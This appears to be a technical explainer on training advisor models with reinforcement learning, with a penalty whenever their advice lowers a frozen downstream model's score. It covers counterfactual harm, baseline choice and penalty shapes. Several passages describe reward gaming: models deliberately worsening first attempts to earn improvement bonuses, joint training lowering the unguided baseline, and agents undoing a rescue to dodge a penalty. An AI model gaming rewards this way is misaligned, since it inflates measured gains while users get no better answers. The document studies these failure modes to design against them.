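# Training a guidance model with a penalty for making another model worse than it is without advice

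## Guidance models and how their advice can make another model worse

A guidance model, or guide, is a language model that writes advice for a second language model. The second model, called the downstream model, reads the user's prompt together with the advice and produces the final answer. Developers build such pairs mainly because many of the strongest models are available only through an API, an interface that lets customers send and receive text but gives them no access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A firm that wants such a model to do better on tax returns cannot retrain it and can only change what it reads. The simplest way to do that is with a fixed prompt, but the same text then has to serve every case. A guide writes new text for each case, and the firm can train it because the guide can be a small model with open weights.

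The setup consists of a prompt, the guide, a frozen downstream model (its weights never change) and a scorer that turns the final answer into a number. For a tax return, the scorer can be a few lines of code that give 1 for the right liability and 0 for anything else. Good advice raises the score, but bad advice can push it below what the downstream model would score without advice. One proposed remedy is to penalise the guide during training whenever that happens.

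### Training a guide on outcomes

Reinforcement learning suits this job because nobody has to know in advance what good advice looks like. The guide writes advice, the advice is scored with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the guide's weights to make high-reward advice more likely. A policy is the rule that turns an input into an output, which for a language model is the probability of each possible text given the prompt. The guide is the policy here, and the downstream model is part of the environment, the outside world that the reward comes from.

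Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is one such algorithm. It samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares each output's reward with the group's average. Training then makes above-average outputs more likely and below-average outputs less likely.

*How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, uses GRPO in exactly this setting. Its method is called Advisor Models. In rough outline, each training step starts with the guide, an open-weight Qwen model, sampling perhaps eight different pieces of advice about a tax profile from the training set. The training code sends the profile with each piece of advice to the downstream model through the API, and the scorer marks each of the eight answers 1 or 0. If three are right, GRPO shifts the guide's weights towards advice like those three and away from advice like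 the other five. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the guide learns nothing from that profile because the scores don't differ.

On tax returns, the downstream model drafts an answer, the guide comments on the draft, and the downstream model revises it. Asawa and colleagues chose this order partly to guard against harmful advice. On software issues, the downstream model is a coding agent, a model that works through a task by running commands and editing files, and the guide adds new advice after every five actions. The guide's reward is 0 for an unresolved issue and 0.5 + 0.5 × (40 − steps)/40 for a resolved one, so a fix in ten steps earns 0.875. In every case, the guide's reward depends only on the final outcome.

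Calls to the downstream model make up much of the cost. With 200 prompts, 20 passes over them and groups of eight, training takes 32,000 calls, which Asawa and colleagues put at thousands of dollars for a frontier model. They therefore trained against cheap downstream models and swapped in expensive ones afterwards. With the cheap models they measured:

| Task, downstream model and measure | No guide | Untrained guide | Trained guide |
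|---|---|---|---|
| Tax returns, GPT-4.1 mini, accuracy | 64.8% | 52.0% | 76.8% |
| Software issues, Gemini 2.5 Flash, share resolved | 61.2% | 52.6% | 61.2% |
| Software issues, Gemini 2.5 Flash, average steps | 19.1 | 13.7 | 14.4 |
| Translation from Kalamang, GPT-4o mini, similarity to a reference translation | 33.1 | 33.2 | 45.8 |

The gains carried over to stronger models, though unevenly. The tax guide raised GPT-5.2's score from 67.2% to 85.6%, while the translation guide raised GPT-5's only from 46.2 to 47.8. On software issues, Gemini 3 Pro used 17% fewer steps (26.3, down from 31.7) and resolved no fewer issues. The abstract of *How to Train Your Advisor* gives 24.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, but that figure fits the counts for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The abstract on the conference's site also gives a different result for taxes, a 71% improvement for GPT-5, where the full paper has 27.4% for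 GPT-5.2. On a standard set of mathematics problems, the trained guide made no significant difference, presumably because it had nothing useful to add.

The worrying results are in the column for the untrained guide. Its advice lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score on tax returns by 12.8 points, even though the downstream model had already drafted its own answer and could have kept it. The test set has only 25 profiles, so each is worth four points, but the drop still amounts to about three profiles. On software issues, the untrained guide's advice reduced the number of steps but also lowered the share of issues resolved by 8.6 points.

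Training turned the average loss on taxes into a gain and removed the loss on software, but its effect on individual prompts is less clear. When the downstream model gets a profile wrong with advice, the reward is 0 whether or not it would have got the profile right without advice. A twelve-point gain could mean that advice corrected twelve points' worth of errors and caused none, or that it corrected twenty points' worth and caused eight.

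### Why well-meant advice lowers a score

Much of the evidence on harmful advice comes from prewritten text: agent skills (folders of instructions that an agent can load for a type of task), context files that describe a code repository, and passages retrieved by search. None of this text came from a trained guide. But as with a trained guide, the downstream model is frozen and receives extra text, and researchers have run it with and without that text.

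Advice may be wrong. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents write skills that a fresh session of the same agent then used. One skill stated that the coordinates in a 3D scan were in millimetres and hard-coded a conversion by a factor of 1,000. In both runs that used it, the agent executed the script without questioning it and submitted a mass that was off by a factor of 1,000, although every other step was correct. Ten days later the benchmark's grader was changed to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the answer had been wrong partly because of which units the grader accepted.

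Sound advice can also do harm by displacing a method that already worked. Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, examined 81 cases in which agents answered questions about US Treasury documents correctly without skills and wrongly with them. In 59 of these, the agent followed a skill's procedure and made a reading error it had not made without skills, such as using the wrong table, definition or year's edition. In another 14, the agent never opened a skill, but the short skill descriptions in its prompt seem to have been enough to change what it did. Tank and Nama assigned these labels from transcripts and comparisons between skill libraries, so the labels are informed judgments rather than results of controlled tests.

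Retrieved passages can completely displace a model's own knowledge. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) includes a test in which a model given passages had to answer only from them. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, it answered the San Francisco 49ers without passages and "Not enough information" with them. Overall, it was about six points more accurate without passages than with untampered ones. The comparison is imperfect because the runs without passages could not include the same instruction, so much of the harm may come from the instruction to rely on the text. Similarly, a test of a guidance model would measure the combined effect of its advice and the wording that tells the downstream model how to treat that advice.

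Advice can also be correct but too difficult for the model to follow. Li and colleagues found that some skills prescribed a solver or framework the agent could not debug, so the run failed before producing a usable result. They found that others prescribed a heavy optimisation pipeline where a simple method would have been enough.

A model's failure to follow advice explains little of the harm the advice does. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents used a packaging tool named uv 1.6 times per task when the repository's context file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Although the agents followed the files, context files written by language models lowered average success by 0.5% on one benchmark and 2% on another, neither of which is statistically significant. They also raised costs by 20% and 23%, which is statistically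 significant.

Harmful advice usually doesn't look out of place. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) traced 125 failed tasks to particular skills, few of which were obviously irrelevant. In 86 of the 125, the skill led the agent to implement a required element wrongly or leave it out. However, only 38 of the failures came from comparing the agent's performance with a skill to its performance without one. In the other 87, the agent failed with one skill and passed with another, which shows that the first skill was worse than the second but not that it was worse than no skill.

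Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories*, offer a compact way to think about all these cases. At a given stage of a task, some courses of action keep success within reach and others rule it out. Under certain regularity conditions,

log-odds of staying on course with guidance = log-odds without guidance + Γ,

where Γ is the logarithm of how much more weight the guidance puts on the good courses than on the bad ones. Guidance helps when Γ is positive and harms when it is negative, and in their model stronger guidance increases the size of Γ without changing its sign. So pressing misaligned advice harder makes things worse.

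The formula implies that, on prompts the downstream model already handles well, bad advice lowers the chance of staying on course more than equally strong good advice raises it. Suppose the unguided model stays on course 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. Advice that multiplies the odds by four raises the chance by 14 points, to 94%, while advice that divides them by four lowers it by 30 points, to 50%.

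### How a rising average hides broken tasks

None of this means that advice is bad on the whole. In SkillsBench, expert-written skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% over 18 combinations of model and agent software, and every one of the 18 improved. Yet 13 of the 87 tasks got worse. The largest drops were 7.4 points, and with three runs per combination that is a net loss of four runs in 54, so chance may account for some of the thirteen. (An earlier release of the benchmark, which *SoK* (2026) summarises, had 16 of 84 tasks getting worse and a worst drop of 39.3 points; the current figures supersede it.)

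Skills that the agents wrote for themselves did far worse. On the three combinations that Li and colleagues tested, pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. These skills are the benchmark's closest equivalent to advice from an untrained guide, but bad advice was only part of the problem. In many of the runs they inspected, the agent never opened the skill, and in some, it wrote the skill at the expense of the task.

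Averages near zero can be just as misleading. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) classifies 92 of 98 software skills as having no detectable effect, four as helpful and two as harmful. But outcomes with and without a skill differed in 31% of its 3,920 paired comparisons.

A single row of Tank and Nama's results makes the arithmetic plain. They ran an agent built on the model MiniMax-M2.7 on 392 spreadsheet tasks, first without skills and then with a library of them:

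- Without skills the agent passed 248 tasks, or 63.3%.
- With skills it passed 45 tasks that it had failed before.
- With skills it failed 41 tasks that it had passed before.
- The new total is 248 + 45 − 41 = 252, or 64.3%.

The pass rate rose by one point even though the agent began failing 41 of the 248 tasks it could already do, about one in six. Across the 18 conditions Tank and Nama tested, skills fixed 553 failures and caused 324 new ones, with at least two new failures in every condition.

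These counts overstate the harm to some extent, because each condition ran only once per task. An agent that passes a task half the time at random will pass without advice and fail with it in a quarter of all pairs, even if the advice has no effect. To account for this kind of noise, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, ran each question 20 times with added text and 20 times without, and subtracted an estimate of the sampling noise. The added text was long strings of meaningless invented words, which contained no advice. On a set of hard science questions (GPQA), the added text raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average accuracy by 8.5 points, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by an average of 21.5 points. GPT-5.5, the steadiest of the models without reasoning, still lost between 4 and 12 points on its worst-affected tenth, depending on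 the benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the questions on which different models got worse. Their experiment did not test real advice, but if the same is true of it, a guide that has learned to avoid harming a cheap downstream model may worsen answers to a different set of prompts once a stronger model replaces it.

The remedy is to include the comparison with no advice in the guide's training. The downstream model answers each training prompt both with and without the guide's advice. The guide receives its ordinary reward unless the advice lowers the score, in which case the training code subtracts a penalty that grows with the size of the drop. Most of the direct evidence for this approach comes from two methods published in 2026, ExecTune and Test-Time Hinting.

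## Defining harm and choosing the unguided baseline

To tell whether a piece of advice does harm, a developer needs to know p, the downstream model's expected score on the prompt without advice, and q, its expected score with that advice. Both are averages over many runs, because the model generates text partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently each time. On a right-or-wrong task, p and q are the model's chances of success.

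The score gap, q − p, is positive when the advice helps and negative when it harms. The size of the harm is max(0, p − q), which equals the drop in the score, or zero if the score doesn't drop. Lingam, Golatkar and colleagues (2026) base the penalty in *EXECTUNE* on this quantity.

Averaging scores over a guide's advice before computing harm can hide the harm. Suppose the score without advice is p = 0.5, and the guide writes two kinds of advice equally often, one giving q = 0.8 and the other q = 0.2. The average score with advice is 0.5, so the guide looks harmless on this prompt, even though half of its advice lowers the score by 0.3. If the developer computes harm for each piece first, the two kinds have harms of 0 and 0.3, which average to 0.15. GRPO compares individual pieces of advice, so it needs the harm of each piece.

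### The four outcomes of a right-or-wrong task

One run without advice and one run with it can turn out in four ways. Tank and Nama's spreadsheet test, with skills in the place of advice, fills in the numbers for 392 tasks:

| | Right with advice | Wrong with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right without advice | Kept right: 207 | Made wrong: 41 |
| Wrong without advice | Repaired: 45 | Left wrong: 99 |

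The harm rate is the share of answers right without advice that are wrong with it, here 41 of 248, or 16.5%. The repair rate is the share of answers wrong without advice that are right with it, here 45 of 144, or 31%. Together with the unguided accuracy they fix the new accuracy:

accuracy with advice = accuracy without × (1 − harm rate) + (1 − accuracy without) × repair rate.

The better the downstream model already is, the less harm it takes to cancel the repairs. With a repair rate of 31%, an agent that passes 63% of tasks unaided breaks even at a harm rate of about 18%, not far above the observed rate, while one that passes 90% breaks even at 3.5%.

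Published rates often use other denominators. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) studied a model that revises its own answers, so its first attempt serves as the unguided answer. Before training, when Gemini 1.5 Flash was asked to look for errors in its solutions to competition mathematics problems (MATH), its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%. Of all problems, 15.8% went from right to wrong. As a share of the right first answers, which is the harm rate as defined above, that is 30%. After training, 1.4% of all problems went from right to wrong, a harm rate of 2.3%. One sentence in the paper's results gives repairs as a share of wrong first answers but harm as a share of all problems, which makes the harm look smaller in comparison than it is.

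### A prompt, a pair of answers and an average

Advice harms a model's performance on a prompt when it lowers the expected score on that prompt. This differs from a wrong answer in one pair of runs or a fall in the average over all prompts. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and advice raises the chance of success on prompt A from 0.5 to 0.9 but lowers it on prompt B from 0.9 to 0.7. The average rises from 0.7 to 0.8 even though advice harms performance on B. On A, where advice helps, a run with advice can still fail when the paired run without it succeeds.

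- The average over prompts rises from 0.7 to 0.8, so by this measure the advice helps.
- The expected score on prompt B falls by 20 points, so for anyone who asks B the advice does harm.
- In 7% of independent pairs of runs on B (0.1 × 0.7), the unguided answer is wrong and the guided one right, so the pair looks like a repair.

Pairs can also look like harm when the advice helps. On prompt A, 5% of pairs do, although the advice raised the chance of success by 40 points.

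The expected score on each prompt is the best of these measures for training. The average doesn't show what happened to B, and a single pair gives only a very noisy estimate of the score gap because it mixes the effect of the advice with luck that no guide can influence.

### Counterfactual harm

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) formally defines the harm of an action by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving no treatment. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the person affected. For each outcome the default could have produced, the definition takes max(0, utility under the default − actual utility), then averages these values, weighting each by the outcome's probability given what actually happened. Benefit is the same with the two utilities swapped, and the expected change in utility equals expected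 benefit minus expected harm.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, since half of those treatment 1 fails to cure recover anyway. But treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1, because half of the patients it kills would have lived untreated.

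The same example applies to guides if prompts take the place of patients. Suppose the downstream model, unaided, always gets half of the prompts right and the other half wrong. A guide that fixes 60% of the wrong answers and spoils none of the right ones raises accuracy to 80%. A guide whose advice gives every prompt an 80% chance of a correct answer also reaches 80%, but it makes the model fail on a tenth of all prompts that it would have gotten right unaided. A reward based only on final answers averages 0.8 for both guides. Subtracting a hinge penalty of κ × max(0, p − q), where p and q are the chances of a correct answer without and with advice, leaves the first guide's average at 0.8 and lowers the second's to 0.8 − 0.1κ.

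Richens and colleagues generalize this argument. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action gives at least as much expected utility with less harm. They prove that for any objective that depends only on the action, the circumstances and the actual outcome, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make a strictly harmful action optimal, even if the system retrains after the change. The proof assumes that the person's utility depends at least partly on the outcome, not only on which action the system takes. Subtracting harm with any positive weight removes the problem in every environment. The result shows that harmful actions can become optimal, but it doesn't show that rewarding final answers usually produces harmful guides.

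Penalising risk doesn't solve the problem either, as another of their examples shows. Alice has invested $80, with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the stake by up to 20, make a trade that adds a certain $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies by 20, so a loss of $100 becomes a loss of $2,000. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the certain $10, however strong the penalty, and may shrink or cancel the investment instead. It treats losses from the market's ordinary swings the same as losses from its own trades. An assistant that penalises harm never lowers Alice's expected return. A guide's reward has the same flaw as the variance penalty if it just subtracts more for wrong answers, because it then penalises the guide as much for a prompt the downstream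 model always fails as for one it fails because of the advice.

The hinge penalty on expected scores does not quite measure counterfactual harm. Suppose every prompt has p = 0.5 and two guides both raise it to 0.8, one in the way treatment 1 does and the other in the way treatment 2 does. The hinge is zero for both. To distinguish them, we would need to know whether a particular failed run would have succeeded without the advice, given the same chance factors. Richens and colleagues can ask this because they assume a causal model that holds chance factors fixed while the action changes. In a language model, the chance factors are the random draws that select each word, and once advice changes the text, there is no natural way to match the draws of one run to those of another. Ignoring this kind of harm loses little, because anyone who asks the question has an 80% chance of a right answer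 with either guide and a 50% chance without one.

### How many cases did the advice spoil?

Doctors can't both give a patient a treatment and withhold it, so a trial compares separate groups and measures only average effects. Kallus (2022) illustrates the problem in *What's the Harm?* with a website test in which half of the users shown each version click. The new version may have affected nobody, or it may have won over every user who wouldn't have clicked on the old one and lost every user who would have. More data of the same kind can't distinguish between these possibilities, except in special cases, such as when all users with the same observed characteristics respond identically to one of the versions.

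The data do give a range for the share of people harmed. If p is the success rate without treatment and q is the rate with it, that share is at least max(0, p − q) and at most the smaller of p and 1 − q. The upper limit holds because anyone harmed would have succeeded without treatment and fails with it. Asawa and colleagues' tax guide raised accuracy from 64.8% to 76.8%, so from these averages alone, its advice could have turned anywhere from 0 to 23.2% of profiles from right to wrong.

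Splitting the prompts by observable characteristics narrows the range of possible values for the share harmed. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and advice lowers accuracy on the easy ones from 0.9 to 0.7 but raises it on the hard ones from 0.1 to 0.6. Overall accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.65, so advice could have harmed anywhere from 0 to 35% of prompts. Calculating the bounds for each half and averaging them gives a range of 10% to 20%.

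A frozen model allows the finest possible split, with each prompt as its own group with its own p and q, because a developer can run the model on the same prompt with and without advice as often as the budget permits. The runs don't affect each other as long as the model keeps no memory between them and anything it altered, such as a code repository, is restored to its original state. Kallus's lower bound then becomes the average of max(0, p − q) over prompts, which is the quantity in the hinge penalty. The hinge therefore measures the least harm consistent with the success rates. If the model answers every prompt the same way each time, the lower and upper bounds meet and the count is exact. If its answers vary, any remaining gap between the bounds comes from not being able to know whether a run that succeeded without advice would also have succeeded with advice under the same random conditions.

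When reruns are impossible, researchers have to make assumptions about the missing information. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) define two quantities for people in a given state. The harm rate is the probability that an action gives a worse outcome than a reference action, and the harm value is the expected size of the loss, counting gains as zero. The harm rate is a share of everyone in that state, not only of those who would have done well under the reference action. They then train a policy on the outcome minus β times the harm rate, where β sets the weight given to harm.

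Their opening example has four patients, each choosing between surgery and medication twice. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases it leaves the patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and lowers the harm rate to a quarter.

To estimate the harm rate, Li, Wu and Shi must assume how strongly a person's outcomes under the two actions correlate, because this correlation can't be determined from data of this kind. The estimate depends heavily on this assumption. When an action raises the average outcome by 0.1 and outcomes under either action have a standard deviation of 0.2, their formula for normally distributed outcomes gives a harm rate of 36% with no correlation and 13% with a correlation of 0.9.

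They tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. With β = 5 and an assumed correlation of zero, the estimated harm rate fell from 0.268 to 0.081, and the estimated outcome fell by about 16%, from 6.06 to 5.11. Their check on the correlation assumption is hard to interpret because the comparison policies have the same harm rates at all three assumed correlations, even though the formula makes those rates depend on the correlation. The developer of a guide can avoid this guesswork about prompts by rerunning the downstream model, which requires extra calls.

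### What to compare the advice with

"Without advice" can mean several things. For Richens and colleagues, asking whether an action did harm includes specifying a default action to compare it with, and changing the default can change the answer. Suppose a patient dies untreated. If a doctor withheld a treatment that clinical guidelines required, the natural comparison is with giving that treatment, and the doctor did harm. If a passer-by with no duty of care did nothing, the natural comparison is with doing nothing, and the passer-by failed to help but did no harm. Richens and colleagues offer no general rule for choosing the default, so the developer of a guide has to decide what would happen if the guide were not there.

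The choice of baseline can change whether guidance counts as harmful. On school mathematics problems (GSM8K), Lingam and colleagues measured 73.46% accuracy for the downstream model with an untrained guide. This was higher than the downstream model's 70.89% alone, but lower than its 75.97% with retrieved worked examples. The guide model alone scored 73.39%.

The best baseline for the penalty is usually the downstream model's performance on the prompt with no added text. Any loss relative to this baseline counts as harm, whether it comes from wrong advice, a longer prompt or the instruction that tells the model how to use the advice, because users suffer the loss whatever its cause. The drawback is that the guide can be penalized for losses it can't avoid. If the instruction lowers the score by five points on every prompt, even neutral advice scores five points below the baseline, and only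 the developer can fix the instruction.

A developer can remove that effect by replacing the advice with neutral text of equal length, inside the same instruction. Then only losses caused by the content of the advice count as harm. But neutral text can also do harm, as Zhang and colleagues' tests with meaningless words showed. If neutral text lowers a prompt's score from 0.9 to 0.6 and the advice gives 0.7, the advice counts as a gain of 0.1 even though the user's score is 0.2 lower than with no added text. Neutral text is more useful for diagnosis, because the difference between its score and the score with no added text shows how much of a loss comes from having extra text at all.

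A firm that would otherwise write one prompt for all cases may prefer to compare the guide with the best fixed prompt it can find. Advice that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.7 then counts as harm if the fixed prompt gives 0.75. This comparison is a sensible test of whether the guide is worth buying, but it counts a missed improvement as harm. It can also miss real harm, because a fixed prompt will lower the score in some cases, and the guide can lower it just as much in those cases without being penalized.

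Guides also use computing power that the firm could give to the downstream model instead. An equal-compute baseline counts advice as harmful if it does worse than using that compute another way, such as sampling more answers and taking the most common one. The result depends on how well the baseline uses its compute. With 32 solutions per problem, Kumar and colleagues gained 7.4% in accuracy by sampling all of them independently and 10.5% by sampling 16 and having their trained model revise each one. Without that training, revision can lower accuracy, as it did in their test, from 52.6% to 41.4%. Suppose a guide comments on the untrained model's drafts and the revised answers are 45% accurate. That is 3.6 points higher than with unaided revision, but 7.6 points lower than the original drafts.

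When a developer replaces one guide with another, the previous guide is a natural baseline. Li, Wu and Shi allow for this by letting an existing policy supply the reference action. Harm then means whatever users lose in the update. If the unguided score is 0.5, the old guide's 0.8 and the new guide's 0.7, the update does harm even though users are still better off than with no guide. But with this baseline, a new guide can inherit a bad guide's mistakes. If the old guide had lowered a score from 0.8 to 0.5, a new one that reaches 0.6 would count as harmless. Small losses can also add up over many updates even if each one looks acceptable, so the comparison with no advice is worth keeping as well.

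The last possible baseline is the guide model's own score when it answers the prompt alone. If the guide does better alone than the downstream model does with its advice, running both models wastes money. But a penalty based on this baseline would punish the guide whenever the downstream model scored lower, even if the advice was sound and the downstream model failed to carry it out. The guide could most reliably avoid the penalty by writing out its full answer for the downstream model to copy, which defeats the purpose of having a stronger model downstream. The guide's own score also changes as it trains, so the baseline would shift.

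### Tasks with many steps

On long tasks, such as fixing software issues, the guide may give advice several times. A developer can compare the advised run with one that never received advice, or with one that received the same advice up to the current step and none afterwards.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) faced a similar choice in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. They wanted agents to do a task without needless damage to their surroundings, so they penalised deviations from a baseline state. They compared three baselines: the starting state, the state if the agent had never acted (the inaction baseline), and the state if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action (the stepwise inaction baseline).

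Krakovna and colleagues' experiments in small grid worlds show how much damage a bad baseline can do. In one world, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry person. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent is penalized if the sushi disappears, whoever causes it, and agents trained with two of the three penalties tested took the dish off the belt. In another world, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Under the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so saving it counts as a deviation. Some agents took the vase off, collected the reward and put it back. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 out of 1 in this world, while agents with some of the penalties scored 0, even though the researchers had tuned each penalty's weight for the best performance.

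When the penalty applies only to falls in the task score, a guide has no reason to undo its successes in this way, because a score above the baseline isn't penalized. But comparing only with a run that never had advice can miss harm done by later advice. Write Sₖ for the expected final score if the agent gets only the first k pieces of advice, so that S₀ is the score with no advice. Suppose S₀ = 0.5, S₁ = 0.8 and S₂ = 0.6. The second piece of advice lowers the expected score by 0.2, but there is no penalty because S₂ is still 0.1 above S₀.

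Stopping the advice at the current step reveals that loss, because the second piece has a score gap of S₂ − S₁ = −0.2. Both runs have to continue to the end of the task. Krakovna and colleagues found that comparing states right after an action misses delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after an agent puts it on the belt. They solved this by continuing both versions with the agent doing nothing, which for a guide means giving no further advice. The runs in which advice stops after the first piece are used both to judge that piece and as the baseline for the second, so eight pieces of advice need nine sets of runs rather than sixteen. The eight score gaps add up to the total effect of the advice.

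Stepwise comparison works poorly when advice only helps as a whole. Suppose the first piece tells a coding agent to start restructuring a module and the second tells it how to finish, with S₀ = 0.5 before any advice, S₁ = 0.2 after the first piece and S₂ = 0.8 after both. Together they add 30 points, but the first piece is penalized for a 30-point loss, so a guide trained this way may learn to avoid any plan that needs a follow-up. The second piece only has to beat a baseline of 0.2. Krakovna and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a car on a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing at any moment, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it too.

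The comparison with a run that never had advice is therefore the better measure of what users lose, and the stepwise comparison is better for finding which piece of advice caused the harm. The stepwise comparison also requires copying the task's exact state at every step. Krakovna and colleagues could do this because they had a perfect model of their grid worlds. A developer can save a copy of a code repository and the agent's history, but can't return a conversation with a customer to an earlier state.

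### When the baseline changes

Running the downstream model without advice costs money, so a developer may do it once and store the results. A stored p is valid only for the model version, settings and scorer that produced it. Suppose the stored value is 0.65, and the provider then updates the model, raising the true unguided score to 0.80. Advice that gives 0.72 still looks like a 7-point gain, although it now lowers the score by 8 points. If the update makes the model worse, good advice can look harmful. A change to the scorer, like the one to SkillsBench's 3D-scan task, can distort the comparison in the same way. It is safest to run the same model version with and without advice at about the same time. If that is too expensive, the developer can rerun a sample of the stored prompts at regular intervals to catch at least the large changes.

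Training the downstream model together with the guide creates a more serious problem, because the training can then change p. Suppose the reward is q − κ × max(0, p − q), with κ = 2, p = 0.7 and q = 0.6, so that it equals 0.4. If training raises q to 0.7, the reward rises to 0.7. But if training makes the unguided answers worse, so that p falls to 0.6, the reward still rises to 0.6, even though no user gets a better answer. The incentive to lower p ends once p has fallen to q, whereas it would continue if the reward were proportional to q − p. The problem doesn't arise while the downstream model is frozen, because training the guide can't change p.

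The closest experiment is again on self-correction, where the same model writes both the first attempt and the revision. Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, rewards both attempts and adds a bonus of α × (second score − first score), where α should ideally be above 1. On a right-or-wrong task with α = 2, two right answers earn 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. In principle, the model can therefore earn more by deliberately getting the first attempt wrong and then correcting it.

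Kumar and colleagues report a different failure, in which a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to give its best answer first and then barely revise it. SCoRe counters this in two stages. In the first stage, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a penalty for diverging from the original model's word probabilities keeps the first attempts close to what they were. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, the bonus applies, and the divergence penalty is weaker.

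First-attempt accuracy on mathematics rose from 52.6% to 60.0%, and second attempts reached 64.4%. Without the bonus, first attempts also reached 60.0% but second attempts reached only 62.6%, so the bonus seems to have improved the revisions without lowering first-attempt accuracy. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, first attempts fell from 53.7% to 52.4% after training, a drop too small to mean much. These results are reassuring, but they come from one model with a direct reward for good first attempts and a limit on how far those attempts could drift. Two models trained together without those safeguards might behave differently.

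As a simple safeguard in joint training, the developer can compute p with a copy of the downstream model saved before training began. Making the current model's unguided answers worse is then not rewarded. Those answers may still get worse for other reasons, so the developer should also reward them directly, as SCoRe does, or limit how much they can change. The saved copy also becomes out of date. If training improves the current model's unguided score from 0.6 to 0.8, advice that lowers it to 0.7 still counts as a gain over the saved copy. The developer can detect this drop only by running the current model again without advice.

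## Choosing the shape and weight of the penalty

A developer who knows p and q, the expected scores without and with advice, still has to combine them into one reward. The plainest reward is q alone. Three alternatives add a term for the gap between q and p, multiplied by a weight κ. They differ in slope, which is how much the reward changes per unit of q:

| Reward | Slope where advice harms (q below p) | Slope where advice helps (q above p) |
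|---|---|---|
| q alone | 1 | 1 |
| Signed gap: q + κ × (q − p) | 1 + κ | 1 + κ |
| Absolute gap: q − κ × the size of the gap | 1 + κ | 1 − κ |
| Hinge: q − κ × max(0, p − q) | 1 + κ | 1 |

To see what the slopes do, suppose that 80% of prompts are easy and 20% are hard. The guide can write in an assertive or a gentle style, or the developer can do without it. The chances of a right answer are:

| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | Mean accuracy |
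|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Assertive advice | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Gentle advice | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.78 |

Assume for now that the guide has to use one style throughout, perhaps because it can't tell which prompts are hard. Rewarding q alone then favours assertive advice, although that style lowers the score on four prompts out of five. The other rewards average out as follows:

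| Reward | Assertive | Gentle | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gap | 0.80 + 0.04κ | 0.78 + 0.02κ | 0.76 |
| Absolute gap | 0.80 − 0.12κ | 0.78 − 0.02κ | 0.76 |
| Hinge | 0.80 − 0.04κ | 0.78 | 0.76 |

### The signed gap

The signed-gap reward equals (1 + κ)q − κp. While the downstream model is frozen, p is constant for each prompt, so the reward is q multiplied by 1 + κ and shifted by a fixed amount. Assertive advice still ranks first at every κ. The larger scale matters only when the reward has other parts, such as a bonus for correct formatting, which then count for less relative to the task score.

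Kumar and colleagues add a bonus for self-correction, α × (second score − first score), which they describe as a heavy penalty on revisions that turn a right answer wrong. The bonus makes every revision count for more, but it gives harm no more weight than repair. Counting the second attempt's own score, the total reward is 1 for keeping a right answer and −α for spoiling it, a difference of 1 + α. The reward is 1 + α for repairing a wrong answer and 0 for leaving it wrong, which is the same difference.

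The first attempts of Kumar and colleagues' model didn't get worse under this bonus, but those of other models have. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) reports that when the reward was only the improvement between attempts, training often increased the improvement by lowering the first attempt's score. In *MM-ReCoder* (2026), which trains a model to write code that reproduces a chart, an improvement bonus with a weight of just 0.1 led to extremely poor first attempts. Giving the first attempt's score a weight of 0.5 in the reward only partly fixed this. *SignRAG* (2026), a system that uses retrieval to translate sign language, avoids the problem by measuring the benefit of retrieval against a frozen copy of the model.

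### The absolute gap

With the absolute gap, gentle advice earns more reward than assertive advice once κ exceeds 0.2, and no advice earns more than assertive advice once κ exceeds 1/3. When κ exceeds 1, no advice also earns more than gentle advice, even though gentle advice harms nobody. The slope above p is negative in that range, so every improvement lowers the reward and the guide does best by leaving the score unchanged.

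This shape makes more sense when any change might be bad. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in their work on side effects, penalising an agent for changing which states it could still reach or how much reward it could still obtain. They compared an absolute penalty, which counts both increases and decreases, with a truncated one, which counts only decreases. In the vase world, every absolute penalty measured against the inaction baseline led agents to put the rescued vase back on the belt, while some truncated penalties avoided this.

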